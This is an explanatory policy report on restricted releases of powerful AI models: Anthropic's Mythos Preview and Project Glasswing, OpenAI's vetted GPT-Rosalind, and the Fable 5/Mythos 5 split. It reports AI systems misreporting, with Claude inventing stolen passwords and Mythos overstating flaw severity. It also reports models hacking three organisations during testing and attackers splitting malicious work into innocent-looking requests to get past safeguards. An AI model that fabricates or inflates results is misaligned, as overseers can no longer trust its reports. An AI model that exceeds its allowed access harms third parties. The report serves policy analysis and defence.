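A developer can delay the risk from a hosted model by limiting who gets it first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of those flaws. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called this a departure from how companies had previously released their leading models.

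### Who got the model, and why

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic argued that AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that less careful groups would soon have equally capable models. Anthropic attributed Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning.

In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic used the model to find thousands of software flaws that the developers did not know about. Many were serious, and every major operating system and web browser had some. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in widely used video software, although automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times. Developers fixed both before Anthropic described them publicly.

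Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing. The project's 11 launch partners included Microsoft, Google and Apple, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Participants were to search their own systems and open-source software for weaknesses, test their defences and share what they learned. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

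Anthropic intended to release models of this kind to the public eventually, with safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards on a weaker model first. In a May update, it wrote that no company, including Anthropic, yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. In June it released a similar model to the public, with classifiers. In October it moved Glasswing's members into a larger trusted access programme, which has three levels of access and which security teams can apply to join.

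### How large the leap was

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at both finding software flaws and exploiting them. An attacker needs both abilities, but the evidence is much stronger for the improvement in exploiting flaws.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, found a clear jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure this ability, into one score and compared it with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

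In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any challenge at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

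UK AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. The institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this version finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Test results therefore apply only to the version tested, even when a newer version has the same name.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, as in the later test of Kimi K3. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access.

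Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests, and that no disaster had followed GPT-5.5's launch. GPT-5.5 finished UK AISI's first simulation in three of ten attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI thinks much of the apparent tie came from comparisons that used an early version of Mythos Preview, or from tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Mythos Preview scored higher on newer, harder tests. The leap in exploiting flaws therefore looks real, but Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was smaller than the announcement alone might suggest.

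It is also unclear whether the jump was a single event. In February, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. Both new models beat that trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's longest tasks every time, so these tasks can no longer be used to measure the limit of its ability.

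The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws publicly recorded in the software of 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

However, Glasswing also brought a large increase in spending on the search for flaws. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same ones, and the effects of the new model and the extra spending can't be separated using the public figures. The security company AISLE says that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used as examples. Recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program, so this is only partial evidence that older models would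 have done as well.

The best evidence against Anthropic's claim comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data and one of the most heavily checked pieces of software in the world. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than earlier tools. But several AI tools had already examined curl, so there may have been little left to find. The result is weaker evidence about how the model performs on less well-maintained software.

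Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered. It can often confirm that a flaw is real by writing a working exploit before a person looks at it, which would save a lot of skilled work. But the model seems to exaggerate how serious its findings are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of the findings as high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

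### Flaws found and flaws repaired

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June that testing with the model had also uncovered flaws in secret government systems. Outsiders can't check most of these totals, because publishing the details before users have installed a fix would help attackers.

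More is public about open-source software, which Anthropic searched itself. Anthropic keeps a running count of the vulnerabilities it has reported to maintainers, the people, often volunteers, who look after each project. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the count for May in a post to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The latest figures, from Anthropic (2026), cover findings up to 2 November, including some by other Claude models.

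| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to have a repair | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a repair | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known repair still rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers repaired about three. At that rate of repair, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

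That estimate is too pessimistic in some respects. Many of the reported flaws are minor, and 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check, so some will be false alarms. Maintainers also repair some flaws without announcing it. Anthropic said in May that the number was also low because most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for repairs. That explained a good deal then, but it can't explain unrepaired flaws reported before August.

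Most of the delay comes from people having to confirm that a flaw is real, write a report, design a repair and check that it breaks nothing else. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic also had a backlog. Its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, confirming 94% of those as real.

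Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, found other problems in the records about five months into the project. In 18 cases, someone had repaired the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic's summary also listed 421 repaired flaws, while its detailed record showed only 202. The mismatch is a good reason to treat the exact numbers with caution, though every version shows far more flaws found than repaired. Schneier had already complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing was getting repaired and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to understand why.

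Companies that repair their own software have done much better. Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many repairs as usual into one release. Businesses using a Claude security tool with Opus 4.7, a model anyone could pay to use, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies being able to change their own code without waiting for a volunteer to respond.

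### The head start for defenders

The argument for restricting Mythos Preview is that it gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model. Suppose attackers get such a model six months after defenders do. If defenders need a month to find and confirm a flaw, a month to repair it and two months to get the repair to users, they finish two months before attackers get their model. But if a maintainer takes five months to look at the bug report, users are still exposed when attackers get it.

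Even a short head start can have lasting value, because a repaired flaw stays repaired after everyone has the model. Anthropic also expects developers to use such models to catch mistakes before they release new software. This could favour defenders in the long run, because they can examine their own code before attackers see it. The danger is mainly in old software that is already in use.

The first condition is that repairs reach users in time. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to repair. That average presumably covers only flaws already repaired, so it leaves out the slow ones. A published repair doesn't protect people who haven't installed it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. A programme that produces thousands of repairs therefore creates thousands of short periods in which people who are slow to install them are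 at greater risk than before.

The second condition is that rivals don't catch up too quickly. GPT-5.5 came close within weeks. This did not end the head start altogether, because OpenAI could monitor its hosted model and block some requests. Open-weight models matter more. They trailed the best closed models by several months on average, but Kimi K3 finished the 32-step simulation once in July, three months after Anthropic announced the first model to do it.

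Anthropic's own models improved just as fast. On a test of complete simulated attacks, Mythos Preview scored 29.2%, and by November Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. If the test has stayed comparable, an ordinary Anthropic model is now better at hacking than the one the company withheld in April, and safeguards now restrict access to that ability, as withholding the model did then.

The third condition, that only the chosen organisations have the model, failed on the first day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems, according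 to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking.

The incident did no known damage, but it shows how hard it is to limit access to approved users when they include dozens of organisations and their suppliers. The model stayed on hosted servers, so Anthropic could still cut off access once it learned of the incident.

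The list can also change for reasons that have little to do with security, so defenders who plan their work around a restricted model depend on decisions they don't control. When a US export order shut down other versions of the model in June, Cisco and Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, kept the preview, but the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

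Withholding a model from the public does not remove the risk from the developer's own work. In July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had hacked into other organisations (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). These were accidents, and no outside user was trying to cause harm.

The head start was therefore worth having, but its benefits were uneven. Companies with their own engineers used the months well. Volunteer projects received more reports than they could handle, and their users gained much less before other models caught up.

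### Large firms and publicity

One objection is that the restriction helps companies that are already powerful. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis from the policy institute IAPS, says Glasswing limits the model to a few major technology companies. Some of them also sell security products, so early access could give them an advantage over smaller competitors. A hospital or town council could not use the model to examine its own systems.

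Anthropic answers that these companies make software that billions of other people use. A repair to a major operating system also protects the hospital, if the hospital installs it. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and let their maintainers apply for access. These are good reasons to start with large software makers, but weaker reasons for how the project spent its money. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for running the model and $4 million in donations for open-source security, although the main shortage was of people who could check and repair flaws. The credits cost Anthropic less than their list price, but giving maintainers more money might have improved safety more.

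Other critics think the restriction was mainly good advertising. Schneier called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and rejected the claim that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes an expert who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the powerful model Anthropic was advertising, and that it was unclear how much people had helped with the results. Calling a product too dangerous to sell does attract attention, and restricting access makes the claim harder to check.

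Willison (2026) took the opposite view on the day of the announcement. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, he argued that the software industry needed time to prepare. Wiblin had made an alarming video about the model, but later, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put the chance that its abilities had been overstated at 50/50.

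The publicity objection is strongest for the model's ability to find flaws, because much of the evidence comes from Anthropic and its partners, and even friendly reviewers are unsure how much credit the model deserves. UK AISI's tests and several outside benchmarks support the company's claims about the model's ability to exploit flaws. Restricting access was justified even if it also helped Anthropic's reputation, because a public release without safeguards would have given many attackers a better tool than they had.

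### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers were already using weaker hosted models before Mythos Preview. In the best-known case, Anthropic detected a spying operation in mid-September 2025 and described it two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company blamed a group working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded.

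Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from examining the targets' networks to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from examining a network to attacking it. The agents used mostly ordinary, freely available security tools. The speed was new, and so was the number of targets a few people could handle at once. At its busiest, the system made several requests a second, faster than people could have.

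Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully automatic attacks.

Security experts disagreed about how much of Anthropic's account to believe. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports suspicions that Anthropic had played down the human role and that the announcement was partly marketing. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* also reports that some experts questioned how autonomous the operation was. Anthropic told CyberScoop that it could not share all its evidence for blaming China, so others cannot test that part of the account.

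Some of the disagreement is about what the percentage means. Anthropic derived it from the pace, number and pattern of requests. A count of this kind gives a routine scan similar weight to the choice of a target, which decides who gets hurt. AI could have done nearly all the steps even if people made nearly all the important decisions, and this is consistent with Anthropic's description. The basic claim is still plausible. CyberScoop notes that researchers at New York University had earlier built a similar system with a public version of ChatGPT and automated large parts of a simulated criminal attack.

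The operators had misled Claude about the purpose of the work, and each task looked legitimate on its own, so a safeguard that judged one request at a time would probably have missed the operation. Anthropic detected it from sustained activity across many requests, but too late to prevent the first break-ins. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, closing accounts and warning the targets.

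If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers in 2025, the model would have been weaker, but only the targets' own defences could have caught the group.

### Misuse of hosted models since then

Later evidence suggests that the Chinese campaign was an early example of a now common use of AI. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to write malicious software or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organised AI to carry out a whole series of steps, rather than for their technical skill.

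Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian intelligence gathering, automated much of its work with Claude. It targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian or European government and defence bodies, and stole hundreds of gigabytes of data. In a separate intrusion in North Africa, the group took more than 300,000 national identity records.

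Criminals did similar things for money. Anthropic describes several people it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, an attacker started with one stolen credential and had full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. According to CyberScoop's summary, Anthropic concluded that state hackers have lost the skill advantage they once had over lone criminals.

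Only one of the misuse cases involved a Mythos or Fable model, and in that case someone tried to copy the model's abilities through its answers. Restricted access and stronger safeguards may have prevented others. But Mythos-class models also had far fewer users and had been available for less time, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it noticed. The absence of known attacks is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about how the models would fare with a wider release.

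The cases also show the limits of withholding the strongest model, since the attackers used models that the public could buy. Anthropic argues that many commentators worry too much about AI writing new exploits, and that attackers gain more from working faster at every stage. Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in writing exploits, so withholding it addressed a serious new danger but did little about the kind of misuse Anthropic was already seeing.

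Identity checks also have limits. One of the criminals stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others, so the activity appeared to come from a legitimate customer. In another case, a researcher in China building military targeting software used a privately run model alongside Claude, and Anthropic could see only part of the work.

Anthropic says that these cases are not typical and that it chose them because they were notable. They also come from one company, which has an interest in appearing capable and vigilant. They are good evidence that serious misuse happens, but they don't reliably show how often it happens or how much of it AI made possible.

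### What is known of biological misuse

Much less has been made public about biology. The September report included five biological cases. McPhillips writes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that they involved infectious diseases and possible work to make pathogens more dangerous. Anthropic banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards, according to FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

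However, Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic could not tell whether this dual-use research was legitimate. It had to judge people's intentions from their questions and behavior, whereas in the hacking cases it could point to stolen records, demands for payment and companies that had lost control of their systems.

Several things may explain the difference. Hacking pays, many people already do it, and an attack can succeed within hours. A biological project needs a laboratory and may fail for months without leaving any sign that a provider could see. Older models may also have offered little help. Anthropic says its tests showed that 2025 models such as Opus 4 were well below the level needed to meaningfully help an expert with dangerous research, so it aimed their safeguards mostly at beginners.

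The lack of a confirmed biological attack therefore doesn't show that the risk is small. A provider can wait until a pattern of hacking is clear and still limit the damage by closing accounts and warning targets. If it waited for proof of harm in biology, a pathogen could already have spread. Anthropic stopped the five users without knowing their purpose, and may have interrupted useful science.

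The users had made that judgement harder by getting around Anthropic's controls on where Claude is available and disguising the purpose of their research. Anthropic would have had better evidence than their questions alone if it had known which institution they worked for and who supervised them.

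## GPT-Rosalind, a biology model for vetted organisations

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's model for the life sciences. OpenAI trained it not to refuse advanced biology questions and gives users access only after checking their organisation. The company announced the model in April 2026 and named it after Rosalind Franklin, whose research helped reveal the structure of DNA.

### From a general model to a biology model

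OpenAI intends GPT-Rosalind mainly for the early stages of drug discovery. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), a new drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years to go from discovery of a biological target to US approval, and better choices at the start improve the later stages. The model can review literature, analyse biological data, suggest hypotheses, plan experiments, and use databases and specialised tools. Its first customers included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna.

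The first version beat GPT-5.4, a general model, on six of 11 tasks in a public benchmark. OpenAI also tested it on unpublished RNA sequences from Dyno Therapeutics and compared its results with 57 past scores from human experts. It ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting what a sequence does and around the 84th at writing new ones. Both rankings are for the best of ten attempts, so a typical attempt would have ranked lower.

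In June OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with further training on biology. GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's main general model at the time. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares the two models.

| What the test measures | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks from working life scientists | 63.4% | 58.8% |
| Linking changes in a laboratory procedure to results | 63.2% | 55.8% |
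| Medicinal chemistry | 27.5% | 25.1% |
| Long analyses of genomic data | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| Finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | 53.3% | 44.1% |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 51.2% | 53.7% |

The extra training raised accuracy on the genomics test by only 1.2 percentage points. OpenAI's product page, *Rosalind*, advertises a 53.7% increase in "performance per token" on that test, but most of the increase comes from the model using 31% fewer tokens, which makes it cheaper to run.

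OpenAI treated the model as High in biology, the same danger level as GPT-5.5 and below its top level, Critical. The model's largest gain was on unpublished laboratory procedures, which depend on tacit knowledge. On two tests of biological design, it scored far below OpenAI's threshold for concern. It picked the one working protein from five very similar candidates 3.1% of the time, compared with a threshold of 50%.

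GPT-Rosalind-5.5 differs from OpenAI's other models more in which questions it will answer than in how much it knows about viruses, and far greater knowledge of viruses is not why OpenAI restricts it. OpenAI did not train it specifically on virology. GPT-5.5 Pro, a general model that runs with about ten times the computing budget, scored 55.3% on the virology test, higher than either model in the table.

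OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, covers the next version. It tests whether the model can predict if a virus's shell will assemble, much like the test Anthropic used in June. General models are also improving at this kind of work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory evidence that proteins designed by its general GPT-6 models attached to five intended targets. Restricting a specialised model will achieve less if general models can do the same work and their safeguards fail.

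### Why OpenAI removed the refusals

A vaccine researcher and someone planning harm may ask a model the same question, and the wording alone doesn't distinguish them. A model that refuses risky questions therefore frustrates many legitimate scientists. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and describes control over who can use it as the "primary safeguard".

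OpenAI still trained GPT-Rosalind to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and the model has the same restrictions on harmful hacking as GPT-5.5. The company also monitors use and requires customers to meet security standards. Its widely available models have automated systems that block unsafe answers in real time, but OpenAI chose not to run these on GPT-Rosalind.

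Without that blocking, OpenAI may discover a harmful exchange only after the user has the answer. It can then close the account, question the organisation and perhaps warn the authorities, but it can't take the information back. Causing harm would still require laboratory work, which gives investigators a chance to act if someone reviews the exchange soon enough.

The model's remaining refusals are the only automatic barrier when a user makes a request, so they have to work. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) makes this point about a general model, noting that a provider may switch off its safety classifiers for trusted users. With the classifiers off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests in one test of hazardous biology, although earlier models had refused them all. OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every request. Refusal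 training can evidently weaken from one version to the next, and vetted users would be the first to encounter the weaker version.

The system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 gives detailed scores for what the model can do, but none for how often it refuses requests about weapons or how often reviewers catch misuse. This may be part of a wider problem, as GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that risk evaluations have focused on standard releases and covered trusted access programmes less consistently. When vetting is the main safeguard, evidence about how well it works is at least as useful as another benchmark score.

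### How an organisation gets access

At first OpenAI accepted only business customers in the United States. It opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in June and ended the trial period in September. The description of the process below draws on OpenAI's application form (*Request access*), the system card and OpenAI's current help page (*GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*).

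1. **Application.** Someone with authority to represent the organisation describes its research and how it would use the model. This person must pass a check of government identity documents and provide basic business information.
2. **Review.** OpenAI considers whether the organisation has a genuine scientific mission, a credible use for the model and a clear public benefit. It also runs business and compliance checks on applicants outside government.
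3. **Internal controls.** The organisation must have a way to report misconduct, measures against misuse by its own staff and a named person responsible for safety. It must also protect accounts from theft.
4. **Acceptance.** An owner or administrator accepts the terms and prices and authorises OpenAI to activate the model. A paid subscription doesn't bring access by itself.
5. **Use.** The organisation may admit only staff who need the model and must remove them when the need ends. It may build internal tools with the model but can't offer access to outsiders through a product of its own.
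6. **Monitoring.** OpenAI looks for signs of weapons work, hacking, unauthorised access or activity that doesn't fit the approved purpose. It can ask questions, demand better security, narrow the access or withdraw it.

OpenAI now approves organisations at two levels, Discovery and Research. Discovery is for everyday work such as analysing data and interpreting laboratory procedures, and provides Rosalind 5.5 with extra safeguards and stricter monitoring. Research is for work at the frontier of biology and adds the newer GPT-6 Rosalind, though only a limited set of approved organisations have received it. An organisation with Discovery access must pass another review to get Research access. OpenAI therefore seems to have concluded that vetting alone was not enough once it admitted a wider range of users.

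OpenAI has a separate programme for its mainline models, the general models the public also uses. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, vetted organisations can use these models for legitimate biological work, such as developing vaccines, analysing genomes or teaching under an institution's supervision. Approval does not give access to GPT-Rosalind. An organisation must name someone to watch for insider threats, and must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. Most customers must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms.

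| Route | What it provides | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Mainline models for approved biological work | Organisations with a biology research purpose |
| Rosalind Discovery | Rosalind 5.5, with extra safeguards | Eligible organisations worldwide |
| Rosalind Research | Rosalind 5.5 and, for some, GPT-6 Rosalind | Eligible organisations that pass a further review |
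| Rosalind Academic Plan | Sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind | Laboratories at US universities |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Free GPT-Rosalind use for defensive projects | Qualified teams worldwide |

### Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense on 29 May 2026 to fund outside developers building defences against disease with GPT-Rosalind. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* that OpenAI opened the model to selected US government bodies on the same day. OpenAI also opened it that day to allied governments with public health or biodefence work. As with Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the aim is to give defenders, in this case people who prepare for outbreaks, a head start.

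OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names four early partners:

- Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds software to check DNA orders by predicting what the ordered sequence would do. This could catch a dangerous design that doesn't closely match any known one.
- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that combines AI, simulation and experiments to develop treatments and vaccines for new threats.
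- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which planned to add the model to a system for screening altered enzymes.
- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development and wants to have vaccines ready within 100 days of a new threat appearing.

These were still plans when OpenAI announced them. Fourth Eon looked forward to testing the model, and Livermore's director of bioresilience said the work "may help" preparedness. Finding out whether GPT-Rosalind shortens vaccine development will take longer, because vaccines still have to go through laboratory work, clinical trials and manufacturing. In its June plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges this and promises to measure results in practice. The plan's approved uses exclude dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or easier to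 spread.

Defensive work can be dual use, because assessing a threat or designing a test for it may require knowing how a pathogen could become more dangerous. For this reason, OpenAI asks applicants about biosecurity and account controls in its application form, *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, but it also favours projects that plan to share their results as widely as possible. Sharing helps public health agencies that can't afford private products. For a few projects, though, the most useful finding may also be the riskiest to publish, and vetting the team doesn't determine which results it should release.

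### How well vetting works as a safeguard

Vetting works best against people with no connection to a real research institution. Someone who wants to misuse an ordinary chatbot can open an account in minutes, and another if the provider closes the first. To use GPT-Rosalind, the same person would need an organisation with a research record, a credible project and somebody willing to take responsibility. Most novices acting alone could not provide these.

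Vetting also gives investigators more information. OpenAI knows the organisation and its approved purpose, so reviewers can question why a cancer laboratory has started asking about an unrelated virus. They can also call the person responsible for safety there. Anthropic lacked this information in its five biological cases. An organisation also has a reason to watch its own staff, because it could lose access if one of them misuses the model.

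The record is more complete for some customers than for others. OpenAI says its review process varies with how the customer uses the model and what information is available to the company. The help page says approval for GPT-Rosalind doesn't automatically include an arrangement called Zero Data Retention. If a customer obtained it, OpenAI would have less to examine afterwards. This is hard to avoid because drug companies have good commercial reasons to want such privacy.

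Insiders are a more serious weakness. The published rules leave employers to do much of the checking of individual users. If 500 organisations each admitted 40 scientists, 20,000 people would have access, but the identity check on the application form would cover only the 500 people who applied. Many employers know their scientists well, and some run background checks. But an employer may miss a change in someone's intentions, and a skilled insider can present a harmful project as part of approved work.

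A scientific career does not prove good intentions either. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes the users in Anthropic's five cases as scientists whose research could have supported biological weapons. Some might have passed a check of qualifications alone. A check of their institution and its approved research would have been harder to pass, and passing it is a better reason to trust a user than a degree.

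A thief who takes over an approved account avoids the vetting entirely. One of Anthropic's cyber cases involved a stolen key, so this is a practical concern. A stolen GPT-Rosalind account would be more useful than an ordinary account to someone seeking biological help, because the model answers more requests and OpenAI doesn't block its answers in real time. Strong login security and promptly removing former staff's access reduce the risk. The 24-hour reporting rule in OpenAI's programme for mainline models would help only once the organisation noticed the theft.

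OpenAI can also misjudge an applicant. A company might hide who controls it, or an honest one might change owners after approval. OpenAI looks for material changes in how a customer uses the model and who its users are, which is better than relying on one check at the start. It still has to make difficult judgements about legitimate research that could do harm, and it has a commercial interest in approving customers. An outside audit of a sample of approvals and refusals would show how well OpenAI makes these judgements.

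Vetting is a reasonable main safeguard for a specialised model whose users mostly work in institutions, and it probably keeps out most unskilled attackers. It is weaker against trained scientists in well-equipped laboratories, who are the model's intended users but could also do the most harm with it. For the riskiest requests, real-time blocking or a second person's approval would add protection that vetting can't provide. Both would interrupt some legitimate work, but they would affect many fewer scientists than refusing advanced biology requests in general.

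### Small laboratories and poorer countries

The access rules suit large organisations. A drug company already has lawyers, a security team and a system for reporting misconduct, while a laboratory with five people may have none of these. Its scientists could be just as trustworthy and need an assistant that can analyse data even more. If only established institutions can pass the checks, access to a better tool will widen their lead over the others.

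The problem is worse in poorer countries, where a laboratory may find it harder to pay for the model or meet the security rules. OpenAI may also have more trouble verifying an unfamiliar institution there and so reject it out of caution. Besides being unfair, this could weaken public health, since outbreaks often begin in places with few resources, where local scientists may be the first to study them.

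OpenAI has answered part of this objection. In June, it announced a workspace that it manages for qualified organisations without a large business account (*Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*). Anyone can use OpenAI's free software for connecting general models to biological databases. Rosalind Biodefense accepts small companies, universities and non-profit groups from any country, and doesn't charge them for the model.

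In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced sponsored access for university laboratories. The head of a laboratory can apply directly, so a small group doesn't need its university to sign a contract. But the plan covers only universities in the United States, and doesn't include the programming interface needed to build the model into a laboratory's own software. A university laboratory elsewhere would have to qualify for free biodefence access or apply as an ordinary institution and pay.

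Vetting itself causes some of this inequality, because checking a small, unfamiliar laboratory takes more work per user than checking a large company. Lowering the standards would weaken the safeguard, but OpenAI could pay for more of the checking, or let a trusted university or public health agency vouch for smaller laboratories and provide the secure accounts. Anthropic, which vets biologists through its own Life Sciences Verification Program, could accept the same checks, so that a laboratory with no compliance staff would have to go through vetting only once.

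## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model with two levels of access

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use it as Claude Fable 5, which had safety classifiers that kept it from answering many questions about hacking, biology and chemistry. A small group of vetted organisations could use it as Claude Mythos 5, with some of those classifiers switched off. Both products have the same weights and differ only in the surrounding software and in who may use them.

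Until then, Anthropic had offered a model this capable only through Project Glasswing. It now judged its classifiers strong enough for a public release, though it admitted that they were stricter than ideal. It later estimated that making them more precise first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

### What happens to a flagged request

Fable 5 has two layers of classifiers. The older one, which Anthropic runs on all its recent leading models, blocks a narrow set of requests related to biological and chemical weapons. The newer one covers much of cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation attempts and some kinds of work on building rival AI models.

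In Claude's apps, a request that triggers the new layer goes to a weaker model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. The user gets an answer and is told which model wrote it. Anthropic argues that this is far better for the user than a refusal, and for most questions it is. A student who asks how cells divide loses little if Opus 4.8 answers.

For developers who build Fable 5 into their own software, the default is instead to block a flagged request and return a category giving the reason, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models. The developer can then send the request to another model, or can turn on automatic fallback in advance. The default matters most for agents that work unattended, because a block partway through a long task can end it. On one test of computer use, Fable 5 scored zero on every task in which a safeguard intervened.

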